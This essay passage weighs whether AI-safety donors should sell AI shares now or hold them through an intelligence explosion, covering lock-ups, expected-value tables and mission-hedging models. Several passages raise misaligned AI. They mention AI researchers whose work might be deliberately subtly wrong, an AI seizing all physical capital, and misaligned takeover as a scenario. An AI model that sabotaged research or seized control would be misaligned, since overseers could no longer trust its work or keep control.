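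Donors could try to reserve capacity in advance, or get an AI company to promise a fixed fraction of its computing to safety research once the explosion starts. Either contract would be hard to enforce in time, given that Anthropic waited six months for a judgment in California. Donors could instead buy chips and keep them, but the chips would lose value every year, and donors would still need permission to run a leading model on them.

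Even a donor who got the computing might waste it. If nobody knows whether the AI researchers are trustworthy, their work might look convincing but be subtly wrong, perhaps deliberately, and people could check only a small part of what 50,000 of them wrote. Studying the inside of a secret model requires access that only its owner can give. A company might also ignore the results, or accept a donor's help and cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

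Carol N objects to a more extreme version of the plan. MacAskill has suggested that donors might "offload" the running of a foundation to an aligned AI. To Carol N, waiting until AI is even more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. People who rent AI researchers but choose the questions themselves keep much more control. They would keep less as spending grew, though, because somebody spending $27 million a day would have to let AI make most of the choices. Carol N would rather use today's AI, which can already do many research tasks, while people still have some control over it.

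### When holders may sell

Most of Anthropic's insiders can't yet sell much. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a set period after a flotation, so that insiders don't flood the market. Anthropic's lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that the company has yet to issue to people who hold options, stock awards or convertible notes. MarketWatch takes these release dates from the final prospectus:

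| Date | Most that can come free | Running total, as part of the 15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | 315 million | 2% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 4% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 6% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 8% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 10% |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later set of results | The rest, over about a year | 100% |

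The November release was for staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the filing capped it at 10% of that group's locked holdings. The December to February releases also include the business partners' Class N stock. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so the partners can sell on the same market as other shareholders.

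Lock-ups prevent many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). An intelligence explosion that began in January and lasted six months could be over before some of them could fund anything.

Once the shares can be sold, a lot of charitable money will arrive at about the same time. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation valuation, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.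 A donor who has cash in December 2026 can therefore fund projects for a few months before most of these other donors can compete. Selling earlier may also bring a better price. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that the end of insiders' lock-ups could contribute to a wider fall in the market.

Some shareholders still can't sell freely after a lock-up ends. American law forbids staff to trade on important information that the public lacks, so an engineer who learns that the company's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly can't sell on that information, even though staff are best placed to see that time to sell is running out. They can schedule sales in advance, but executives and directors who rely on such a plan must wait at least 90 days before the first sale, and other employees at least 30.

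Shares in private companies are harder still to sell. Before its flotation, Anthropic warned that it did not let special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to pool investors' money) buy its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that many claimed to have access anyway. Some had only signed agreements with authorised holders, which are hard for a company to police. Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight could have delayed the flotation. Still, investors in such a vehicle depend on a middleman to pass on the proceeds, and might have to sue for them just when they need the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work and invested early in Anthropic, has said that illiquidity limits how much he can give if timelines are very short.

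### Deciding in advance

Many donors avoid some of these problems by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor gives up the shares permanently, usually avoids tax on the gain, and later advises the charity where to send the money. The money can stay in the fund for decades because American law sets no deadline for paying it out, but it can't go back to the donor's household or fund a candidate's campaign. A donor who agrees with Carol N about elections therefore needs money outside the fund.

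Michael Dickens has such a fund. It holds money he made at a technology start-up and may be most of what he will ever give. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he assumes that his money will stop mattering after the singularity, his term for the arrival of transformative AI. He wants to give the same amount every year until then, but he doesn't know how many years that will be. If he gives a tenth of the fund each year and the singularity comes after three years, 70% of it goes unused (ignoring investment returns). If he gives a third each year and the singularity comes after ten, he has nothing to give for the last seven. Someone who shares his assumption should worry more about the unused 70%, unless the best opportunities appear in the last few years.

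A promise to give provides much less protection than a completed gift. Canelakes notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledges and that the amount depends on the share price. If the share price halved, the $112 billion pledged would become $56 billion. Staff have a stronger reason to complete their gifts, because the company matches some of them by up to three to one. A $1 million gift from an employee could send as much as $4 million to charity. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the other shareholders bear the cost of the match.

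Many of the people who own these shares also build AI, and they will be busiest during an intelligence explosion. Suppose an engineer has $100 million to give in grants of $1 million and spends 20 hours on each. The grants would take 2,000 hours, a full working year, when the engineer's job may already fill nearly every waking hour. It might take a few weeks now to choose someone to make the grants and give that person legal authority to sell the shares and spend the proceeds.

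## How do payoff and need combine in one estimate?

A donor can compare giving a dollar away now with keeping it in AI shares through the transition. The method is to estimate how much good the kept dollar would do in each outcome, weight each estimate by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. If giving now counts as 1, keeping the shares is better only when the total is above 1. The calculation is:

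good done by holding one dollar = the sum, over all outcomes, of *p* × *g* × *k* × *v*

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, and *g* is the factor by which the holding grows as a share of world wealth. *k* is the chance that whoever is in power honours the claim and lets the holder spend the proceeds. *v* is how much good a given share of world wealth does in that outcome, compared with spending the same share now. Of the five conditions a share must meet to do any good, *g* covers capturing gains and avoiding dilution, *k* covers title and the freedom to sell and spend, and *v* covers whether anything worth buying is for sale.

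| Outcome | *p* | *g* | *k* | *v* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 0.25 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State capture | 0.20 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Multipolar outcome | 0.35 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.158 |
| Early settlement | 0.20 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.34 |

These numbers are illustrative. The 15 comes from the forecast, discussed with the multipolar outcome, that the average AI investment will grow 15-fold relative to world wealth. The rest are guesses that fit the arguments so far. The table treats the outcomes as mutually exclusive, so "early settlement" means a settlement that people reach without a takeover or a capture first.

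Under capture, *k* is low because rulers who leave shares alone may still restrict what the owners do with them. It is higher in the multipolar outcome, where courts work but voters may take a lot. A settlement falls in between, since it might protect property or divide everything equally. The settlement has the highest *v* because a donor might be able to buy claims to space that few others want for the same purpose.

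With these numbers, a dollar kept in AI shares does about a third as much good as a dollar given now.

### Which guesses could change the answer

Better protection for property would not reverse the result. If every government and settlement were certain to honour shares, so that *k* was 1 everywhere except after a takeover, the total would rise only to 0.90. Ruling out a takeover alone, and scaling up the other probabilities to sum to 1, would raise the original total to 0.46.

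The guesses about *v* matter more. Raising *v* in the multipolar outcome from 0.05 to 0.2 brings the total to 0.82, and holding breaks even at about 0.26. Someone who expects rich owners to leave shared aims unfunded could reasonably choose a value that high. With *v* at 0.2, a donor who also expects the 22-fold gain forecast for Anthropic, instead of 15-fold, would get a total of about 1.2 and should hold.

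A much larger *g* would decide the question by itself. If the very aggressive investor's 400-fold gain applied in the multipolar and settlement outcomes, the total would be about 9. But nobody has justified the 400-fold figure in detail, and few donors could invest much money at such returns.

Donors can also easily count the same problem twice. Suppose a regime lets donors pay for vaccines but not for opposition newspapers. A donor who cares only about newspapers can record the ban as a low *k* or as a low *v*, but counting it in both makes holding the shares look worse than it is.

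The opposite mistake is to count the growth in a donor's own wealth but ignore the growth in other donors' funding. In Carol N's example, a donor's $1 billion grows tenfold but falls from half of all philanthropic funding to 1% of it. If influence depends only on that fraction, the donor ends up with a fiftieth of the original influence. With *g* = 10, this makes *v* equal to 0.002, a twenty-fifth of the multipolar figure in the table. That is probably too pessimistic for causes that few other AI shareholders support, but a donor who uses a large *g* for the whole industry has to consider how many like-minded people will have the same gain.

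Multiplying the averages for each outcome can also overstate the expected payoff, because the companies that win the most may be the likeliest targets for expropriation. Suppose that in half of multipolar futures the shares grow 28-fold and the holder has a 30% chance of keeping and using them, while in the other half they grow twofold and the chance is 90%. The averages are still 15 and 0.6, which multiply to 9. But the expected payoff is 8.4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, for an average of 5.1. This correction alone would lower the total from 0.34 to about 0.28.

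### Payoff and need can move together or apart

The worry about AI shares is that they pay when money is least needed. The covariance between payoff and need measures this. It is positive if the shares tend to pay more when money is needed more, and negative if they tend to pay more when it is needed less. It equals the average of payoff times need across outcomes, minus the average payoff times the average need.

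A share's payoff in the table is *g* × *k*, the growth a holder can expect to be able to use. Its sign with need depends on whether "need" refers to what money could have done before the outcome or to what it can do afterwards:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Good per unit afterwards | Need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| State capture | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
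| Multipolar outcome | 0.35 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Early settlement | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 4.35 | 0.0615 | 1 |

The average payoff times the average good done afterwards is about 0.27. The average of the products is 0.34, so the covariance is about +0.08. With need defined this way, the shares tend to pay slightly more in outcomes where money does more good.

The positive covariance comes entirely from the takeover, where both the shares and the money are useless. Among the three outcomes in which people keep some control, the covariance is about −0.02, because shares pay the most in the multipolar outcome but money does the most good after a settlement. The positive figure is therefore no reason to buy AI shares, since it mainly reflects an outcome in which a donor is no worse off without money.

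The last column gives the good a dollar could have done if spent before the outcome, in a world heading for it. This value is highest where a takeover was coming, because early spending might have prevented it, and lowest where things would have turned out tolerably anyway. The numbers average 1, to match the value of giving now. With this column, the covariance is about −2.1.

The two columns use different scales, so the 2.1 can't be compared directly with the 0.08. Converting both to correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1, gives about +0.28 for need afterwards and −0.90 for need beforehand. The worry is therefore very strong for need beforehand and, with these guesses, wrong for need afterwards.

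Only the numbers for need afterwards belong in the formula, because the shares pay after the outcome, when the money can no longer change it. Using the beforehand column for *v* would give 2.28, wrongly implying that holding was more than twice as good as giving.

### A foundation that invests in what it opposes

Economists have studied a case where the money does arrive in time. Brigitte Roth Tran, who coined the term "mission hedging", presented the first formal model of how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business it opposes in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017).

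In her model, a foundation wants to reduce some harmful activity, such as smoking. It chooses its investments, and then an unpredictable event changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the investments. The foundation sees what has happened and spends everything it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a little money from one asset to another, its expected benefit per dollar moved is:

covariance of need with the extra return + average need × average extra return

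"Need" is the benefit of one more dollar to the foundation, and the extra return is how much more the new asset earns than the old one. Combining them is the covariance calculation again. The foundation gains from switching to tobacco shares if they do well when smoking rises and money becomes more useful, unless their average return is too low.

Money can become more useful as the harm grows for either of two reasons. Each increase in the harm may do more damage than the last, as when a species survives losing part of its habitat but dies out when it loses the rest. Or the foundation's remedy may help a fixed share of the people affected. An advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps twice as many people when there are twice as many smokers.

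Roth Tran divides the benefit further into average return, exposure to the whole stock market, and risk specific to the company. Investors normally try to remove company-specific risk by owning many companies. A foundation might want some of it, because events that raise tobacco profits without affecting other companies may also create more work for an anti-smoking charity. Foundations that avoid tobacco altogether or ignore their mission when they invest miss this benefit.

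Her longer version of the model includes reasons not to buy the shares. Buying them might help the company expand, donors might give less, and the foundation's managers might hate owning them. She finds little evidence that ordinary share purchases change what a company does. In one model she cites, environmentally minded investors would have to make up at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before their boycott led it to clean up. She also calculates that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most had no donations to lose. But she found no agreement on how large these effects are and recommends judging each case separately.

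For AI shares, the model's most important assumption is that the foundation can spend its money after the event, so *k* is always 1 in the formula. An anti-smoking charity, for example, still exists in a year when smoking rises, and its broker still sends it the proceeds. The model leaves out the possibility that the harm destroys the charity or the companies it owns, or that a government freezes the account.

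Donors who sell before the outcome come much closer to meeting her assumptions. Suppose AI shares rise eightfold beforehand in worlds heading for a takeover, because progress there is fast, and fourfold in all other worlds, for an average gain of fivefold. Using the table's figures for need before the outcome, the covariance is +1 and the need-weighted gain is 6. An investment that rose fivefold in every world would have a need-weighted gain of only 5. AI shares can therefore be a good hedge for donors who sell before the outcome, even if they are a very bad hedge for donors who wait until after it.

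The eightfold rise is an assumption too, since a scandal or a crash could come first.

### How good a hedge are AI shares?

Roth Tran shows when a foundation should hold some extra shares, but not how many. Michael Dickens tried to estimate how many. He started with the usual model of how investors trade risk against return and added the assumption that money becomes more useful in direct proportion to the size of the problem.

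For causes in general, he thought an ideal portfolio would put roughly 5% to 20% into a hedge, after adjusting for risk. Across the assumptions he considered reasonable, the hedge improved the donor's expected results by only 0.01% to 0.3%. Someone with most of their money in one old investment would do better to diversify first.

In 2022 he applied the model to AI. To compare a hedge fairly with a diversified portfolio, he supposed that a donor would borrow enough to make both equally volatile. On his figures, a global mix of shares and bonds would return 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, and a basket of AI companies would return about 7% with a volatility of 25%. If the donor borrowed at 2% to raise both to 30% volatility, the global mix would return about 12% and the AI basket about 8%. The AI basket has to make up that gap to be useful as a hedge.

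He doubted that it could, because share prices follow technical progress only loosely. Across all industries, he found a correlation of about 0.2 between revenue growth and share returns. Shares in semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American market as a whole. A bakery can hedge against the price of wheat much more easily, because wheat contracts track that price almost perfectly. The bakery's finances are also more sensitive to what it is hedging against. If wheat costs 90 cents for every dollar of bread, a 5% rise in its price cuts the bakery's profit by nearly half, whereas a donor's need for money doesn't double when AI progress runs 5% ahead of expectations.

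Dickens found that hedging AI progress usually, though not always, looked worse than the diversified portfolio with borrowing. He estimated a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not add to such a hedge, and a 60% chance that they should not hold extra AI shares at all. The second number is lower because a donor might also buy the shares in the belief that other investors underestimate AI. To look better than an ordinary diversified portfolio, AI shares had to beat the market by only about one percentage point a year, even when the other assumptions were unfavorable to hedging. They had to beat the market by ten points a year to look better than the more ambitious portfolio that Dickens preferred.

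Dickens's data on AI progress and share prices stop in 2021, before chatbots had made AI companies much money. Anthropic's revenue now depends directly on how capable its models are, so its shares may track AI progress better than semiconductor shares did then. Volatility can also understate the dangers of borrowing. By his own estimate, a well-diversified portfolio at his chosen level of risk would have lost about 70% in the 2008 crisis and 85% in the Great Depression.

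The assumption about need may be the weakest part. Dickens compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. If AI will arrive soon, a good idea found today is more valuable because other people have less time to find it later. But if progress is so fast that nobody can finish the research, an extra dollar may do less good. In that case, a donor should want money in worlds where AI progress is slower, which is the opposite of a hedge. When he modelled money as mattering only through the chance of solving alignment before advanced AI arrives, he found no reasonable numbers that favoured hedging.

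The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, as an online exchange between two investors shows. One assumed that AI shares would return 20% a year if advanced AI came soon, and that money would then be ten times as useful. On those assumptions, hedging was worth an extra 2% a year. The other pointed out that volatile investments grow more slowly than their average return, by about half the square of their volatility. For shares with a volatility of 30%, that is 4.5 percentage points a year, compared with 1.1 for a market with a volatility of 15%. This correction turned the extra 2% into a loss of 1.1%. But if money would be a hundred times as useful, hedging was worth an extra 24% a year even after the correction.

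Dickens's model, like Roth Tran's, leaves out the risk that no one will honour the shares. Including it would make holding AI shares through a takeover look even worse, but would matter much less to someone who planned to sell beforehand.

### Paying extra for insurance

Ordinary investors may also want AI shares as a hedge, for selfish reasons. If AI takes their jobs, the shares might replace some of their lost income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this could raise the price of AI shares. Chen, who works at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and had AI agents generate nearly all the rest. Chen warns in the preface that one result, about why households might block AI development, is wrong as written. The modeled prices do not depend on that result.

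In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Because the household is poorer, it values an extra dollar about three times as much as before. It wants to buy founders' stakes and shares in private AI companies but can't, so it bids up the price of shares in public AI companies.

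The price of a share as a multiple of its yearly dividend then depends on how likely the singularity is and how likely it is to kill everyone:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With a 1% yearly chance and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. A 20% risk of extinction narrows the gap, because the shares are worthless as insurance if no one survives.

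Part of the higher price reflects faster expected growth, but Chen attributes most of it to demand for insurance. An altruist who isn't worried about personal income therefore pays for protection that is worth more to other investors, and gets a lower return on each dollar. This is another reason for the altruist to sell, because a household worried about its income may value the shares more.

The model assumes that companies pay dividends in every future except extinction. It has no outcome in which people survive but a government or an AI cancels their shares. Adding one would be simple, because owners get nothing from their shares in either case. If a singularity had a 20% chance of leaving all shares permanently cancelled, and no chance of causing extinction, share prices in the model would be the same as in the rows with a 20% risk of extinction.

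Other economists divide the possibilities in a similar way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, ask how far market prices can forecast the arrival of transformative AI. They consider aligned AI that speeds up growth and unaligned AI that risks extinction. Neither case covers a world where people survive but lose their property. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a capable enough AI might ignore human property rights, take all physical capital, and leave people with whatever income it chose, perhaps none. Its policy analysis then assumes that humanity avoids this.

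The formal models cover returns and need in the most detail and mostly treat *k* as given. That simplification is sensible for tobacco shares, but for AI shares it leaves out much of the problem.

### Estimates for a million dollars

The forecaster behind the 15-fold figure has also estimated how much good $1 million would do in different uses, measured in millionths of the value of preventing an AI takeover. The forecaster repeatedly calls the estimates for later spending unstable, and also says that many of the claims behind them lack a written justification. Dividing each estimate by the one for giving now puts them on the scale of the formula:

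| Use of $1 million | Millionths of preventing a takeover | Compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits now | about 1.5 | 1 |
| Computing power during an intelligence explosion, after average investment growth | about 0.4 | 0.27 |
| The same, after better investment growth | perhaps 1 | 0.67 |
| Claims on space after the transition | about 0.5 | 0.33 |

At 1.5 millionths per million dollars, an extra $1 billion for safety nonprofits would do as much good as lowering the chance of a takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The forecaster adds an unspecified bonus to this estimate, for the good side effects of such gifts, and also to the estimates for computing power. The table leaves out this bonus.

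The estimate for claims on space is very close to the 0.34 in the worked example, but only by coincidence. It is based on the money's share of world wealth growing 150-fold, ten times as much as in the example. With 15-fold growth and everything else unchanged, the estimate would fall to 0.05 millionths, about a thirtieth of the good done by giving now.

Published guesses at the price of space vary even more. One estimate put a millionth of the reachable universe at $20 million, so $1 million would buy 0.05 millionths. With Thomas Kwa's range of $5 million to $500 million, it would buy between 0.2 and 0.002 millionths. A millionth of the universe is worth the same as a millionth of preventing a takeover only if the future after a prevented takeover would be as good, for its size, as the donor's own slice. MacAskill thinks the average surviving future is only a tenth as good as the best. If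 so, the donor's slice could be worth about nine times as much by comparison, which would raise the 0.05 figure to 0.45.

The comparison with giving now also depends on how much other people give. The forecaster expects AI safety nonprofits to receive about $1.6 billion in 2026. According to another estimate, doubling the rate of giving would roughly halve the good done by the next dollar. The formula measures everything relative to that dollar, so every *v* would double, and the total in the worked example would rise from 0.34 to 0.69. This matters for a donor with $2 billion to spend this year, but not for one with $10,000.

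Safety nonprofits may not be able to use most of the money that altruists hold. The forecaster assumes that the nonprofits' spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while invested money doubles each year. Each year's spending therefore requires only 80% as much money invested today as the previous year's, and about $7 billion invested today would cover all the years until superintelligence. If investments grew 1.7-fold a year, the total would be about $25 billion. The forecaster expects more than $100 billion, in today's money, to become available for AI safety.

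On these estimates, donors as a group should spend more on nonprofits now but would still have most of their money left. The forecaster would spend most of the remainder on computing power during the intelligence explosion, where tens of billions might do some good. In the meantime, the forecaster advises Anthropic shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can, because AI safety donors' wealth already depends far too much on one company and they can find similar returns elsewhere.
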